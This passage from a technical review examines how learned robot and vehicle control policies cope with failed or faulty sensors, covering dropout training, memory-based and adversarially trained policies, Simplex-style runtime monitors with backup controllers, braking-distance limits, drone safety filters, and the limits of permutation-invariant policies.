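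They then tested walking on the real robot without readings from its shin and tarsus joints, which have no motors of their own. The ordinary policy, given zeros in place of the missing readings, fell whenever either shin sensor was missing. The masked policy never fell, even with all four sensors missing. At the commanded speed, Cassie should have covered the 2.4 m test distance in about 9.7 seconds. The masked policy took between 7.7 and 9.3 seconds with sensors missing, and 10.1 seconds with all of them working.

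This evidence is unusually direct, because most studies of training on failures are done entirely in simulation. It is also narrow, with only two trials per condition. The researchers never removed the motorised joints' sensors, which the robot's low-level motor controller needs.

In all these tests, the policy also received a correct mask. Peri and colleagues assume that something else has already detected the fault, as do Liu and colleagues in their sensor-failure test. Like the drone's mask, theirs does not protect against a frozen sensor that it still marks as valid. Modality dropout therefore needs a fault detector, such as a residual check or surprise-based sensor rejection, and the policy acts on false readings until the detector responds.

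### Memory

A policy with memory can resolve the ambiguity in the pole example by inferring the sign from the last sine reading and the pole's motion since then. A recurrent network or a window of recent readings lets the policy learn this inference without a separate imputation program.

Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, study memory with a random model of sensor failure. At each time step, a working sensor fails with one fixed probability, and a failed sensor recovers with another. Sensors also belong to groups that fail and recover together, as they would if they shared a power line. A reading arrives only if both the sensor and its group are working. The share of time that sensor i is available is

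uᵢ = [p_recover / (p_fail + p_recover)] × [g_recover / (g_fail + g_recover)],

where p refers to the sensor and g to its group.

They also prove a limit on the harm. Let S be the total future reward that a policy loses by acting on incomplete readings, with later losses counting less by a factor γ per step. With probability at least 1 − δ,

S ≤ μ + C × min{ √(2τ ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²)) + (4/3)τ ln(2/δ), 1/(1 − γ) },

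where the average loss μ satisfies

μ ≤ [L_Q L_π / (1 − γ)] × Σᵢ (1 − uᵢ)hᵢ.

L_π is the most the policy's action can change per unit change in its readings, and L_Q is the most future reward can change per unit change in action. hᵢ is the average size of reading i, and C is L_Q L_π times the sum of the largest possible readings. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the condition of the robot and its sensors depends little on how they started, and it grows when outages last longer.

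For the pole policy, L_π is 30, the largest of its weights. If the sine is missing 10% of the time and has an average size of 0.2, the average error in the force is at most 30 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.6 N. This bound is smaller for a policy that reacts less sharply to its readings, but one that reacts too weakly cannot balance the pole.

The bound is much less useful for long outages. With γ = 0.99, the value in the experiments, and 95% confidence, the term for bad luck reaches its maximum of 100C once τ is about nine steps. The policy would lose that much if the worst possible error occurred at every step, so the theorem then guarantees nothing new. Its assumptions also exclude permanent failures and faults that depend on what the robot is doing, such as a cable that comes loose when the robot shakes. The proof covers only policies that act on the current readings, not the policies with memory in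 the same study.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues tested those policies on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator. They trained each type of network eight times with sensor failures, and every policy received a mask. The transformer, which attends directly to a window of past readings, had the highest median score on all four robots. Recurrent networks often did worse than networks without memory, and otherwise did little better. With all sensors working, the network without memory frequently scored highest, so memory may be a disadvantage on a machine with reliable sensors.

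However, the failures in these tests were very short. At each step, a working group had a 55% chance of failing and a missing group had a 90% chance of recovering, so readings were available about 61% of the time and the average outage lasted 1.1 steps. A missing group was therefore twice as likely as a working group to be working at the next step. The experiments support using a transformer for flickering signals, such as those from a loose connector, but they provide little evidence about sensors that stay dead.

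Noronha and Liang cite a study with better results for recurrent networks. In Aikins and colleagues (2024), recurrent policies outperformed both memoryless networks and classical filters when sensor readings dropped out.

*Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a four-legged robot's policy with more missing data. The policy is a transformer that takes each of 49 readings and commands at each of 15 time steps as a separate input, 735 in all. Training removes a random share of these inputs. With half the inputs missing, the policy earned 94% of the reward of a teacher policy with complete information, while a recurrent network earned 79%.

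Separate inputs for each body sensor worked here, although they had made training unstable for Peri and colleagues. This is probably because this policy learned by copying the teacher's actions, which gave it a correct answer at every step, while Peri and colleagues relied on trial and error. The four-legged robot still needs a separate program to detect faulty sensors and remove their readings.

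### Wrong readings without a mask

Training can also include readings that are present but wrong. In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) corrupt recordings from a car's sensors by adding a constant bias, adding noise, or replacing a channel with its average value. They train a transformer to reconstruct the original signal. It receives no mask marking the corrupted readings, so it must use the other channels to identify them. The researchers then freeze this network and train a small second network to estimate how fast the car is sliding sideways, which is expensive to measure directly.

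The new estimator replaced a physical sensor on a self-driving Lexus LC 500 on a race track. When sensors failed, it allowed the car to race reliably, while an estimator trained only on healthy data could cause the car to leave the track. This removes the need for a fault detector, at least for faults the network can recognise. However, the network is an estimator inside a larger control system and does not choose the car's actions.

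### Training for the worst failure

Random dropout treats every sensor alike, although losing one may matter far more than losing another. Worst-case training instead uses an adversary, a program that picks the most harmful change to the readings.

Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced a mathematical model for this in 2020, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary alters the observation before the policy receives it, but doesn't change how the world behaves. The goal is a policy that maximises total reward under the most harmful alterations the adversary can make. In most such work, the adversary may change every reading, but only by a small amount ε. For the pole policy, whose weights add up to 43, a limit of ε = 0.05 lets the adversary change the force by at most 43 × 0.05 = 2.15 N. Losing the sine changes the force by 6 N, so protection against small changes to every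 reading doesn't necessarily protect against the loss of one.

Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, give the adversary a different power, which is to remove up to k readings completely. The goal is to find

max over π of min over u of v(π, u),

where v(π, u) is the expected total reward of policy π when the set of readings u is missing for the whole run. This matches a dead sensor better than flickering does.

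Their experiments use k = 1. Every 5,000 steps, the training program measures the policy's score, a, with each reading removed in turn. It then removes each reading in future training with a probability proportional to 1/a. If a robot scores 1,000 without its first reading, 500 without its second and 100 without its third, the program removes them 8%, 15% and 77% of the time. The researchers chose these probabilities instead of always removing the reading whose loss lowers the score most, so that the policy wouldn't forget how to cope with losing the others.

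They compared this with uniform random removal on three simulated robots, scoring each policy with the most important reading removed. Training against the adversary did better on all three, and its advantage grew with the number of readings (11 for Hopper, 17 for Walker and 105 for Ant). On Ant, the randomly trained policy did very badly in this worst case. With 105 readings, uniform sampling removes any particular one in fewer than 1% of training runs, which may be too rarely for the policy to learn to do without it. Averaging the scores over the removal of each of the 105 readings could easily hide this weakness.

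Stahlhofen and colleagues report these gains as curves averaged over five training runs, and they tested only one missing reading at a time. Ant has 5,460 possible pairs of readings, so testing every combination this way would soon become too slow.

### Whether an explicit fault estimate helps

A policy could also estimate what has failed and use that estimate as an extra input. The most detailed comparison concerns actuators (the parts that move a machine) rather than sensors. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) simulated a floating platform with eight thrusters that could weaken, stop working or stick open.

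Most of their policies trained with a critic that had access to the true faults. A critic is a second network that predicts future reward during training and is not used afterwards. The table gives success rates with four faulty thrusters.

| Policy | Critic knew the faults | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the true faults at every step | Yes | 82.4% |
| Recurrent network | Yes | 70.2% |
| No memory | Yes | 66.4% |
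| Recent history, through an untrained network | Yes | 64.4% |
| Recent history, through a network trained to estimate the faults | Yes | About 59% |
| Best recurrent network | No | 4.0% |

The policy that produces the estimate scored 11 percentage points lower than the recurrent policy. Those two policies also differ in the kind of memory they have, so a fairer comparison is with the untrained network, which scored 64.4%, about five points higher than the estimating policy. A policy given the true faults scored 12 points higher than the recurrent policy, so correct fault information is useful. An engineer might still accept the estimating policy's lower score to get an estimate that a mechanic can read.

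The last row shows that training on failures does not always help. The recurrent policies in that row trained on the same thruster faults as the others but learned almost nothing from them. None of these figures applies directly to sensors, because healthy sensors still show how the platform responds when a thruster fails, whereas a sensor fault corrupts the evidence the policy would need to identify it.

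### Faults outside the training range

Critics object that training on sensor failures covers only the faults someone thought of. A mask partly addresses this objection, because if a detector marks every faulty reading as missing, the policy only has to learn to act without it, whether the sensor froze, drifted or came unplugged. The detector then has to recognise the unforeseen faults.

Even so, a policy with many sensors cannot be trained on every combination of failures. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) examines a controller for the hot gas in DIII-D, an experimental fusion reactor. The controller has 114 sensor channels that can be switched off, which allows about 2 × 10³⁴ combinations. In real sessions, 33 of the channels (29%) were broken. The researchers trained policies in simulation with different dropout rates and tested them with those 33 channels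 missing.

| Training | Average error in the plasma's shape |
|---|---|
| Each channel missing 10% of the time | 5.4 cm |
| Each channel missing 30% of the time | 4.1 cm |
| Always the same 33 channels missing | 3.4 cm |

The policy trained at 30% had almost certainly never been trained on this exact combination of missing sensors, but its error was only 0.7 cm larger than that of the policy trained solely on that combination. The policy trained at 10% did clearly worse. Generalising to a new set of missing sensors therefore seems much easier than generalising to a larger number of them. Training at 50% or 70% did not help either, so designers need to know roughly how many sensors will fail.

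The four-legged robot's policy had a similar limit. It performed well with half its inputs missing at random, but poorly when Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed 71% of them by taking out whole sensors and the older half of the history. Its performance recovered only after further training.

There is less evidence about new kinds of faults. Brandt and colleagues tested their car estimator on a sensor that gave twice the true value, a fault not included in training, and report better robustness to both seen and unseen failures. A doubled reading is quite similar to a biased one, so this test does not show how the network would handle swapped channels or late data.

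Training a policy on more sensor faults can also make it perform worse. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) write in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* that walking robots trained with very noisy maps of the ground become cautious and tend to struggle where they need agility or precise footing.

Some researchers let the policy continue learning after the fault. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), a group of networks updates its weights at every time step. After completely losing a sensor, a simulated robot travelled much farther with this learning switched on than with it off. The drawback for safety is that the weights in use are no longer the ones engineers tested.

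Relearning can also be slow. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) found that simulated robots returned to nearly normal performance within minutes on simple tasks but needed days on complex ones. For a robot arm with corrupted sensor readings, learning a new policy from scratch worked best. Until the new policy is ready, something else has to keep the machine safe.

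## The case for a separate monitor and a backup controller

A learned policy may have millions of weights, and nobody can work out in advance what it will do with every possible set of readings. Supporters of runtime monitors argue that nobody needs to if a simpler program can overrule the policy in time, because engineers then only have to prove that program safe. The policy can be as complex as its task requires, and can even keep learning in use, because the safety argument does not rely on it.

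A monitor can also watch for a consequence, such as a car getting too close to an obstacle, and intervene whether the cause is a crossed cable, a dirty lens or a badly trained policy. But the monitor also needs sensor data, so a sensor fault can mislead it too.

### The Simplex arrangement

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this idea for control systems with a design called Simplex. A complex controller, here the learned policy, does the normal work. A decision module checks the policy's actions and, when necessary, hands control to a safety controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify.

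The decision module must switch to the safety controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) expresses this with two sets of states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the safety controller can keep the machine within the limits from then on.

For example, suppose the only limit is that the pole must not hit the track, and the motor can push the one-kilogram cart with at most 20 N. The cart then accelerates at about 20 m/s², which is too little to right a pole that leans by more than about 64 degrees. A pole at 70 degrees is still admissible, but no controller can right it. If the pole is already falling, it becomes impossible to right at a smaller angle.

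The decision module checks the state only at intervals, so it also needs a margin. A common method is to multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the time between checks, and shrink the recoverable set by that amount. The module switches to the backup controller as soon as a check finds the state outside the smaller set.

Engineers can rarely calculate the recoverable set exactly, so they use a smaller region that they can prove is safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that these guarantees become conservative when the proven region is restrictive. The backup then takes over in situations the policy could have handled.

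The module also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. A loose sensor cable could easily cause rapid switching between the controllers, which can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires a dwell time, a minimum period under the safety controller before the policy may resume.

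### How early a car has to brake

For a car, the safety controller can simply brake. If the car travels at speed v, brakes with deceleration a and starts braking after a delay L, it needs a distance of

D = vL + v² / (2a).

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the car covers 7.5 m before it starts braking and 15 m while braking, or 22.5 m in all. If the monitor first detects an obstacle at 21.1 m, the car hits it at about 4.6 m/s. Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the monitor can guarantee a stop:

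v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

| Delay before braking | Highest safe speed with 21.1 m to stop |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 17.7 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 14.4 m/s |
| 1 s | 11.8 m/s |
| 2 s | 8.3 m/s |

The A330's flight computers waited one second before rejecting an air-data unit. A car whose monitor waited that long to confirm a danger would have to drive a third slower than a car whose monitor reacted almost at once.

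The formula comes from Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*. Their monitor finds obstacles with a lidar and a geometric algorithm that separates them from the ground. Because the algorithm isn't learned, they could calculate from the angles of the laser beams how tall an obstacle must be for the monitor to detect it at a given distance. For an object 0.75 m high, such as the back of a sedan, the calculation gave a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, which implies a stopping distance of about 21.1 m.

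The design was tested in 2,400 simulated runs at speeds of 5 to 40 m/s, some of them with the obstacle deleted from the main driving software's list of detected objects. The monitored car did as well as one that braked from the first moment at speeds below the speed limit, but had more collisions above it. This is good evidence for the formula, but the limit is slightly too high. It was calculated with a delay of 0.01 seconds, while the monitor's two programs together took up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s. That time does not include waiting for the next lidar scan.

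The guarantee covers only obstacles that the main software fails to detect and that stand still or move away. If the software detects a deer and drives into it anyway, the monitor does not intervene, because it cannot determine whether swerving would cause a worse crash.

### Sentinel

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Christopher Agia's 2026 thesis, describes Sentinel, a monitor for tasks such as closing a box with a robot arm, where no simple formula can predict failure. Sentinel has one detector for erratic behaviour and another for lack of progress.

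The first detector, STAC, relies on the fact that many robot policies plan further ahead than they act. In most tests, the policy planned 16 actions, carried out the first four and then planned again, so 12 actions of each plan overlapped with the next. If the policy is working well, the overlapping parts should agree.

A direct comparison of two plans would cause false alarms, because these policies choose randomly among good options. One plan may pass an obstacle on the left and the next on the right. STAC instead draws a batch of 32 or 256 plans each time and compares the batches statistically. One of its measures, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

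D = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b),

where a and a′ are plans from the earlier batch, b and b′ are plans from the later one, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones. If half of each batch goes left and half goes right, D = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the policy then settles on the left, D is 0.5. If it switches from always right to always left, D is 2.

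STAC adds up these values during a run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from successful runs. A theorem shows that this keeps the chance of a false alarm on similar runs within a chosen level, but it doesn't guarantee that STAC will catch failures. A 5% level requires at least 19 successful runs, and the test on a real robot used 10.

The second detector is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. It receives the elapsed time, the time limit, a description of the task and a video of the run so far, at roughly one image per second. It classifies the run as "ok" or "failure". Sentinel stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm.

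The table gives the share of failed runs that each detector caught, followed by the share of successful runs in which it raised a false alarm.

| Task | STAC | Vision-language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Closing a box, mostly lack of progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Covering an object with a cloth | 12% / 7% | 79% / 16% | 82% / 20% |
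| Pushing in a chair (real robot) | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The cloth task shows why Sentinel needs both detectors. The policy often released the cloth too early but did so consistently, so STAC missed 88% of the failures. Taking a majority vote over three differently worded prompts improved the combined result to 88% of failures caught and 11% false alarms. The chair results come from only 20 runs, so each percentage could easily be off by 10 points or more. The vision-language models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

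Both detectors are slow compared with what braking a car requires. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, STAC's alarms came on average 14.7 seconds into a 24-second task, and the vision-language model's came after 21 seconds. These times are measured from the start of the task, not from the policy's first mistake, so an engineer can't use them as the delay L in a stopping calculation. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average just to produce an answer.

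The STAC experiments varied the sizes and positions of objects but did not include sensor failures. STAC would probably detect noise, spikes or a flickering camera, since these make successive plans disagree. It would probably miss a constant bias. If a camera reports every object 5 cm too far left, every plan is wrong by the same 5 cm and the plans still agree. Slow drift would be similarly hard to detect.

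The vision-language model might detect that the biased arm repeatedly misses its target. It would be unlikely to detect a faulty force sensor before something visibly broke. Because the researchers queried it only twice per run, it would also be unlikely to detect a spike that caused harm between queries. If its video came from the policy's own camera and the picture froze just as the task appeared finished, the model could approve whatever the robot did next.

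### Drones with unreliable satellite positions

Delivery drones find their positions from satellite signals, and in cities, reflections from buildings can cause errors of tens of metres. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested two ways of protecting a policy that keeps drones apart. Every second, the policy holds each drone's speed or raises or lowers it by about 2.6 m/s.

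Both methods start by assuming the worst. The researchers model a reported position or speed as

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ,

where s is the true value, ξ is a false value that an attacker chooses to hide danger, and R is the severity of the degradation. The false value can differ from the true one by at most 60 m along each axis, or 2 m/s in speed. The filter assumes a severity R_max, so with R_max = 0.7, the true position is within 42 m of the reported one along each axis. The filter moves each pair of drones 42 m towards each other and makes them approach each other faster by up to 1.4 m/s each.

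The first method, action filtering, uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive when the situation is safe. For two drones at distance d that approach each other at speed c, it is

h = d² − 100² − αdc,

with distances in metres. Zongo and Wei count any approach within 100 m as a near mid-air collision. The parameter α, usually 5 seconds, determines how much the approach speed matters. The filter blocks any action that would reduce h by more than a fifth in one second.

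Suppose one drone is catching up with another, and the reports put them 300 m apart and closing at 10 m/s, which makes h 65,000. If the rear drone speeds up, h falls to about 54,600. That is above the required 52,000, so a filter that relied only on the reported values would allow it. In the worst case given the sensor uncertainty, the drones are 216 m apart and closing at 12.8 m/s, and h is only 22,800. Speeding up would reduce h to 14,800, below the required 18,300, so the filter blocks it. Holding speed narrowly meets the requirement. The filter's safety margin widens as sensor uncertainty grows.

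The second method, observation filtering, gives the worst-case positions and speeds to the policy and lets it choose the action.

Zongo and Wei tested action filtering and observation filtering in a simulator with about 65 drones per episode on crossing and merging routes, and ran 100 episodes for each setting. Action filtering made almost no difference. The table shows the average number of near collisions per episode with and without observation filtering, for R_max = 0.7.

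| Severity R | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The 90% reduction is large, and average minimum separation also rose from 250 m to 375 m. The filter caused more near collisions when the satellite signals were perfect, but only about six more in 100 episodes. With R_max set to 0.1, the filter gave little protection, and with 1.0 it was too cautious when signals were good.

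Zongo and Wei attribute the difference between the methods to their time horizons. The barrier function covers only the next second, while the policy has learned manoeuvres that take many seconds, and overriding one step can spoil the whole manoeuvre. They add that their barrier function was hand-designed and added after training, and that other researchers have had good results training the barrier function and policy together.

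This experiment counts against the idea that the policy need not be trusted. The successful method corrects the policy's information and then relies entirely on the policy, so it gives no protection if the policy responds badly. Only action filtering can offer a guarantee that does not depend on the policy. That guarantee would fail if the errors exceeded the assumed limit, or if the headings were wrong, because the filter treats reported headings as correct.

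### When the monitor reads the same faulty sensor

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller. If the decision module receives false readings, it can approve an unsafe action or switch too late.

Suppose the braking monitor's lidar overstates every distance by 10%. When the monitor measures 21.1 m, the obstacle is 19.2 m away, and a car that starts braking at 17.7 m/s hits it at about 5 m/s. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 10%, they can put 19.2 m into the formula and lower the speed limit to 16.9 m/s. Fog shortens the lidar's range, and the same calculation then gives a lower limit. But if the lidar freezes and keeps reporting an empty road, no finite margin helps.

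Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, analyse what a monitor may safely share with the system it checks. They draw the software as a graph whose arrows show where faults can spread. The obstacle monitor may use the learned system's lane detection, because neither obstacle detection nor lane detection depends on the other's output. It may not use anything upstream of the learned obstacle detector, such as a shared preprocessing step, because a fault there could disable both the detector and its monitor. If the fault reaches the monitor with probability 0.5, and a missed obstacle causes an unsafe action with probability 0.9, the chance of an unsafe action is 0.45, whereas it would be zero with a separate monitor.

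A fault in a shared sensor can affect every component that uses it. In the simulated car, the learned driver and the monitor both use lidar, and the proof assumes that no sensor fails. The proof therefore shows how to guard against faulty software but does not establish safety when sensors fail.

An independent monitor needs at least one sensor that the policy does not use, preferably of a different type, with its own power supply, calibration and processing. A radar, for example, could still detect a car ahead if mud covered the camera. If the monitor has to share the policy's sensors, it can use residual tests to decide when to stop using one, but the time these tests take adds to the braking delay.

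### Machines that cannot simply stop

Stopping has drawbacks even for a car. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and their co-authors placed an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. A monitor without lane information braked so often that the car finished only one of ten runs. With lane information, the car finished seven. A stationary car on a motorway also endangers the traffic behind it.

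Other machines have no safe stopped state. The robot Cassie fell over when researchers cut its power, and the drones in Zongo and Wei's simulation cannot fly slower than 7.5 m/s. The backup has to keep controlling such machines, so it needs working sensors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling and then pulling up. This maneuver is much simpler than ordinary flying, but the system still needs data on which way is up and how close the ground is.

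*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) considers an air taxi that flies among homes and workplaces and must detect and avoid obstacles while landing. If the fault that triggers an emergency landing also disables the obstacle detector, the backup controller has no safe manoeuvre available.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't require a complicated backup controller to be verified in advance. Before each new action, the decision module checks whether a complete sequence of backup commands would keep the machine safe afterwards. If so, it stores that sequence and allows the action; otherwise, it follows the last sequence that passed. Mehmood and colleagues used this design to prevent collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft whose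 neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. A stored sequence could also keep a machine safe during a brief loss of sensors, if the readings were correct when the module checked the sequence.

Spacecraft face this problem throughout their missions, often too far away for anyone on the ground to intervene in time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers on learned control in space. They found that hybrid designs can combine learned policies with established controllers and safety mechanisms, but that any safety claim depends on its assumptions and most of the evidence comes from simulation.

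## Whether accepting any input order protects against wrong readings

A permutation-invariant policy can handle crossed cables without a fault detector, threshold or backup controller. Advocates of such policies sometimes suggest the same property helps when sensors break. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, for example, lists sensor noise and hardware failure among the reasons a policy's inputs may change, and predicts that an invariant policy will stay coherent when some channels are noisy. If that held in general, engineers could leave out much of the fault handling that aircraft rely on.

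### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is f(x[s]) = f(x), where x[s] contains the same readings as x in another order. A sensor fault turns x into x + e, where e is the error. Unless the error happens only to reorder the readings, the guarantee does not constrain f(x + e).

A function that is invariant to input order can still be extremely sensitive to errors in its inputs. For example, the average of the cosine and sine of the pole's angle and its angular velocity is invariant. Multiplying that average by a million keeps it invariant, but an error of 0.001 in one reading then changes the result by about 333.

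A controller needs a separate mechanism to protect against each kind of error. In their Atari experiments, Derstroff and colleagues made the action independent of the objects' order by averaging, and independent of the whole scene's position on the screen by subtracting one object's position from all the others. They describe these two properties as independent of each other and write that losing either can cause catastrophic failure.

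The subtraction also removes sensor errors that shift every position by the same amount. If the player is at 50 and the ball at 80, a camera that reports every position 5 too high gives 55 and 85, and the difference is still 30. If only the ball's position is 5 too high, the difference becomes 35. If only the player's position is wrong, the relative position of every other object is wrong.

### One wild reading in the cart-pole policy

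In the cart-pole version of AttentionNeuron, tanh keeps every weight between −1 and 1, but Tang and Ha pass the values through unchanged. An error e on a channel with weight w therefore moves the weighted sum by w × e, and nothing limits e.

In the three-channel example, the sine had a weight of 0.75, the angular velocity had 0.25, and the final layer multiplied the sum by 40 to get 11 N. Suppose the gyroscope spikes to 50 radians per second and the weights stay the same. The sum is then

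0.75 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 50 = 12.65,

and the force is 506 N. The policy with fixed weights computes 30 × 0.2 + 10 × 50, which is also 506 N.

The weights would probably change, because each key depends on the channel's readings. But Tang and Ha compute the keys with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. As the reading grows, the weight approaches a fixed value, and unless that value is exactly zero, the product of the weight and the reading keeps growing. Even if the gyroscope's weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01, the spike would still add 20 N.

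The network that Pedersen and Risi built with a plain average has the same weakness. Each unit's output includes a term proportional to its current reading, so one extreme reading can move the average by any amount. Tang and Ha's image-based policies are less exposed because they rescale each patch to a standard range and use attention weights that add up to one. A damaged patch can still receive most of the weight, but its values are limited.

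### Mean, median and breakdown point

The mean and the median both ignore the order of their inputs. But with angle-of-attack readings of 2.3, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees, only the median stayed correct, so its protection against the wrong reading cannot come from ignoring input order.

Statisticians measure this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the readings that can move the result without limit if they take arbitrary values. For a rule T that combines n readings X, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) defines it as

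ε*(T, X) = min { m/n : sup |T(X) − T(X′)| = ∞ },

where X′ is any version of X with m readings replaced. For the mean, one reading is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n. For the median it is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n.

Some authors count the largest share of wrong readings that a rule tolerates instead of the smallest share that breaks it. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses this convention, under which the share for the mean is zero for any number of readings.

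| Readings | Wild readings the mean tolerates | Wild readings the median tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 (33%) |
| 5 | 0 | 2 (40%) |
| 10 | 0 | 4 (40%) |
| 101 | 0 | 50 (49.5%) |

The share of wrong readings the median can tolerate approaches one half as the number of readings grows. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), one half is the best possible for rules whose result shifts by the same amount when every reading is shifted by that amount. The condition is needed because a rule that always returns zero is unaffected by wrong readings, but it is useless.

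A high breakdown point does not help when most of the sensors fail in the same way, as the airspeed probes did on Air France flight 447. It also requires several readings of the same quantity. The median of the five readings from the cart and pole (0.2, −0.1, 0.98, 0.2 and 0.5) is 0.2, which describes neither the cart nor the pole. If the machine has only one sensor for the sine, a fault in that sensor corrupts every reading of the sine, and no method of combining the channels can outweigh it with correct readings. Simply replacing the sum in AttentionNeuron with a median would therefore not work.

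### A useless channel and a needed one

Advocates' best reply is that attention can learn to give a misleading channel almost no weight. The cart-pole policy had trained without noise channels, yet adding five barely changed its score. Tang and Ha suggest that a similar system could pick out the few relevant channels among thousands of noisy ones.

Ordinary networks do not ignore uninformative sensors by default. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) tested policies trained with several standard algorithms by adding noise to a sensor that gave no useful information, or by fixing its output at zero or five. The performance of a policy trained with the algorithm SAC fell rapidly. A second SAC policy, trained with noise on that sensor, learned to ignore it.

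But ignoring an extra channel of noise solves the problem completely, because the policy still has all the information it needs. A fault in a needed channel removes some of that information. The three-channel example, where the correct force is 11 N, gives the following forces.

| Problem | Weight of the affected channel | Force |
|---|---|---|
| An extra channel reports noise of 0.1 | 0.05 | 11.2 N |
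| An extra channel reports noise of 0.1 | 0 | 11 N |
| The sine is frozen at 0.7 | 0.75 | 26 N |
| The sine is frozen at 0.7 | 0 | 5 N |

Even if attention ignored the frozen sine reading completely, the policy would still lack the sine's true value. It could act well only if it could infer that value from the other channels.

Tang and Ha also used linear regression to reconstruct the five readings from the layer's 16-number summary. The regression recovered 63% of the variation in the cosine, 62% in the cart's velocity, 55% in the angular velocity, 35% in the position and 23% in the sine. The summary therefore contains much of the gyroscope's signal, and presumably would contain its errors too. Tang and Ha did not corrupt any of the five needed readings in their tests.

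Adding extra copies of each sensor does not make the layer ignore a faulty one. Suppose the three-channel policy receives every reading three times and an engineer divides its output by three. If one of the three sines freezes at 0.7 and all three keep their weight of 0.75, the force is 16 N. Taking the median of the three sines first would give the correct 11 N.

### Mistaking a faulty channel for another

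Tang and Ha's policy infers what a channel measures from how its readings change and how they respond to the policy's actions. A constant bias leaves both almost unchanged, so the policy would probably identify the channel correctly and give the biased value full weight. Other faults change these patterns, and the policy could then mistake a faulty channel for a different one.

A simple example is a position sensor mounted backwards. When the policy pushes right, the cart's position rises and the sine of the pole's angle falls. The reversed sensor reports a falling value, so its channel resembles the sine. If the cart is 0.5 m right of centre, the sensor reports −0.5. A fixed-weight policy multiplies this by 1 and adds −0.5 N instead of 0.5 N, an error of only 1 N. A policy that treats the channel as a sine multiplies it by 30 and adds −15 N, an error of 15.5 N.

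Misidentifying a faulty sensor can also reduce the harm. A reversed gyroscope reports −0.5 when the pole turns at 0.5 radians per second. Its reading rises after a push to the right, as the cart's velocity does, so the controller may mistake it for that velocity. Treating the reading as an angular velocity lowers the force from 11 N to 1 N, while treating it as a cart velocity, which has a fifth of the weight, lowers the force only to 5 N.

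These cases are constructed, and a trained network might respond differently because it could combine the channels in other ways. They still show that a policy can handle every reordering perfectly and turn a minor fault into a serious one. Intermittent faults may be especially troublesome because the policy might have to identify the channel again each time, as Tang and Ha's policy did after repeated reshuffles.

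### A walking policy that ignores the order of its joints

The closest experimental evidence comes from URMA, a policy that Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024), in *One Policy to Run Them All*, trained to walk with 16 different simulated robots. The robots have between 8 and 24 controlled joints, so the policy has to accept lists of different lengths. Each joint comes with its readings o and a description d, which includes its position on the robot, its axis of rotation and its torque limit. The policy combines the joints as

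z = Σⱼ w(dⱼ) × g(oⱼ),

where w and g are learned functions that all joints share. The order of the joints doesn't affect this sum, provided that each description stays with its readings. The feet have a similar sum. The policy also computes each motor command from that joint's description, so the commands follow the joints when someone reorders the list, which AttentionNeuron cannot do.

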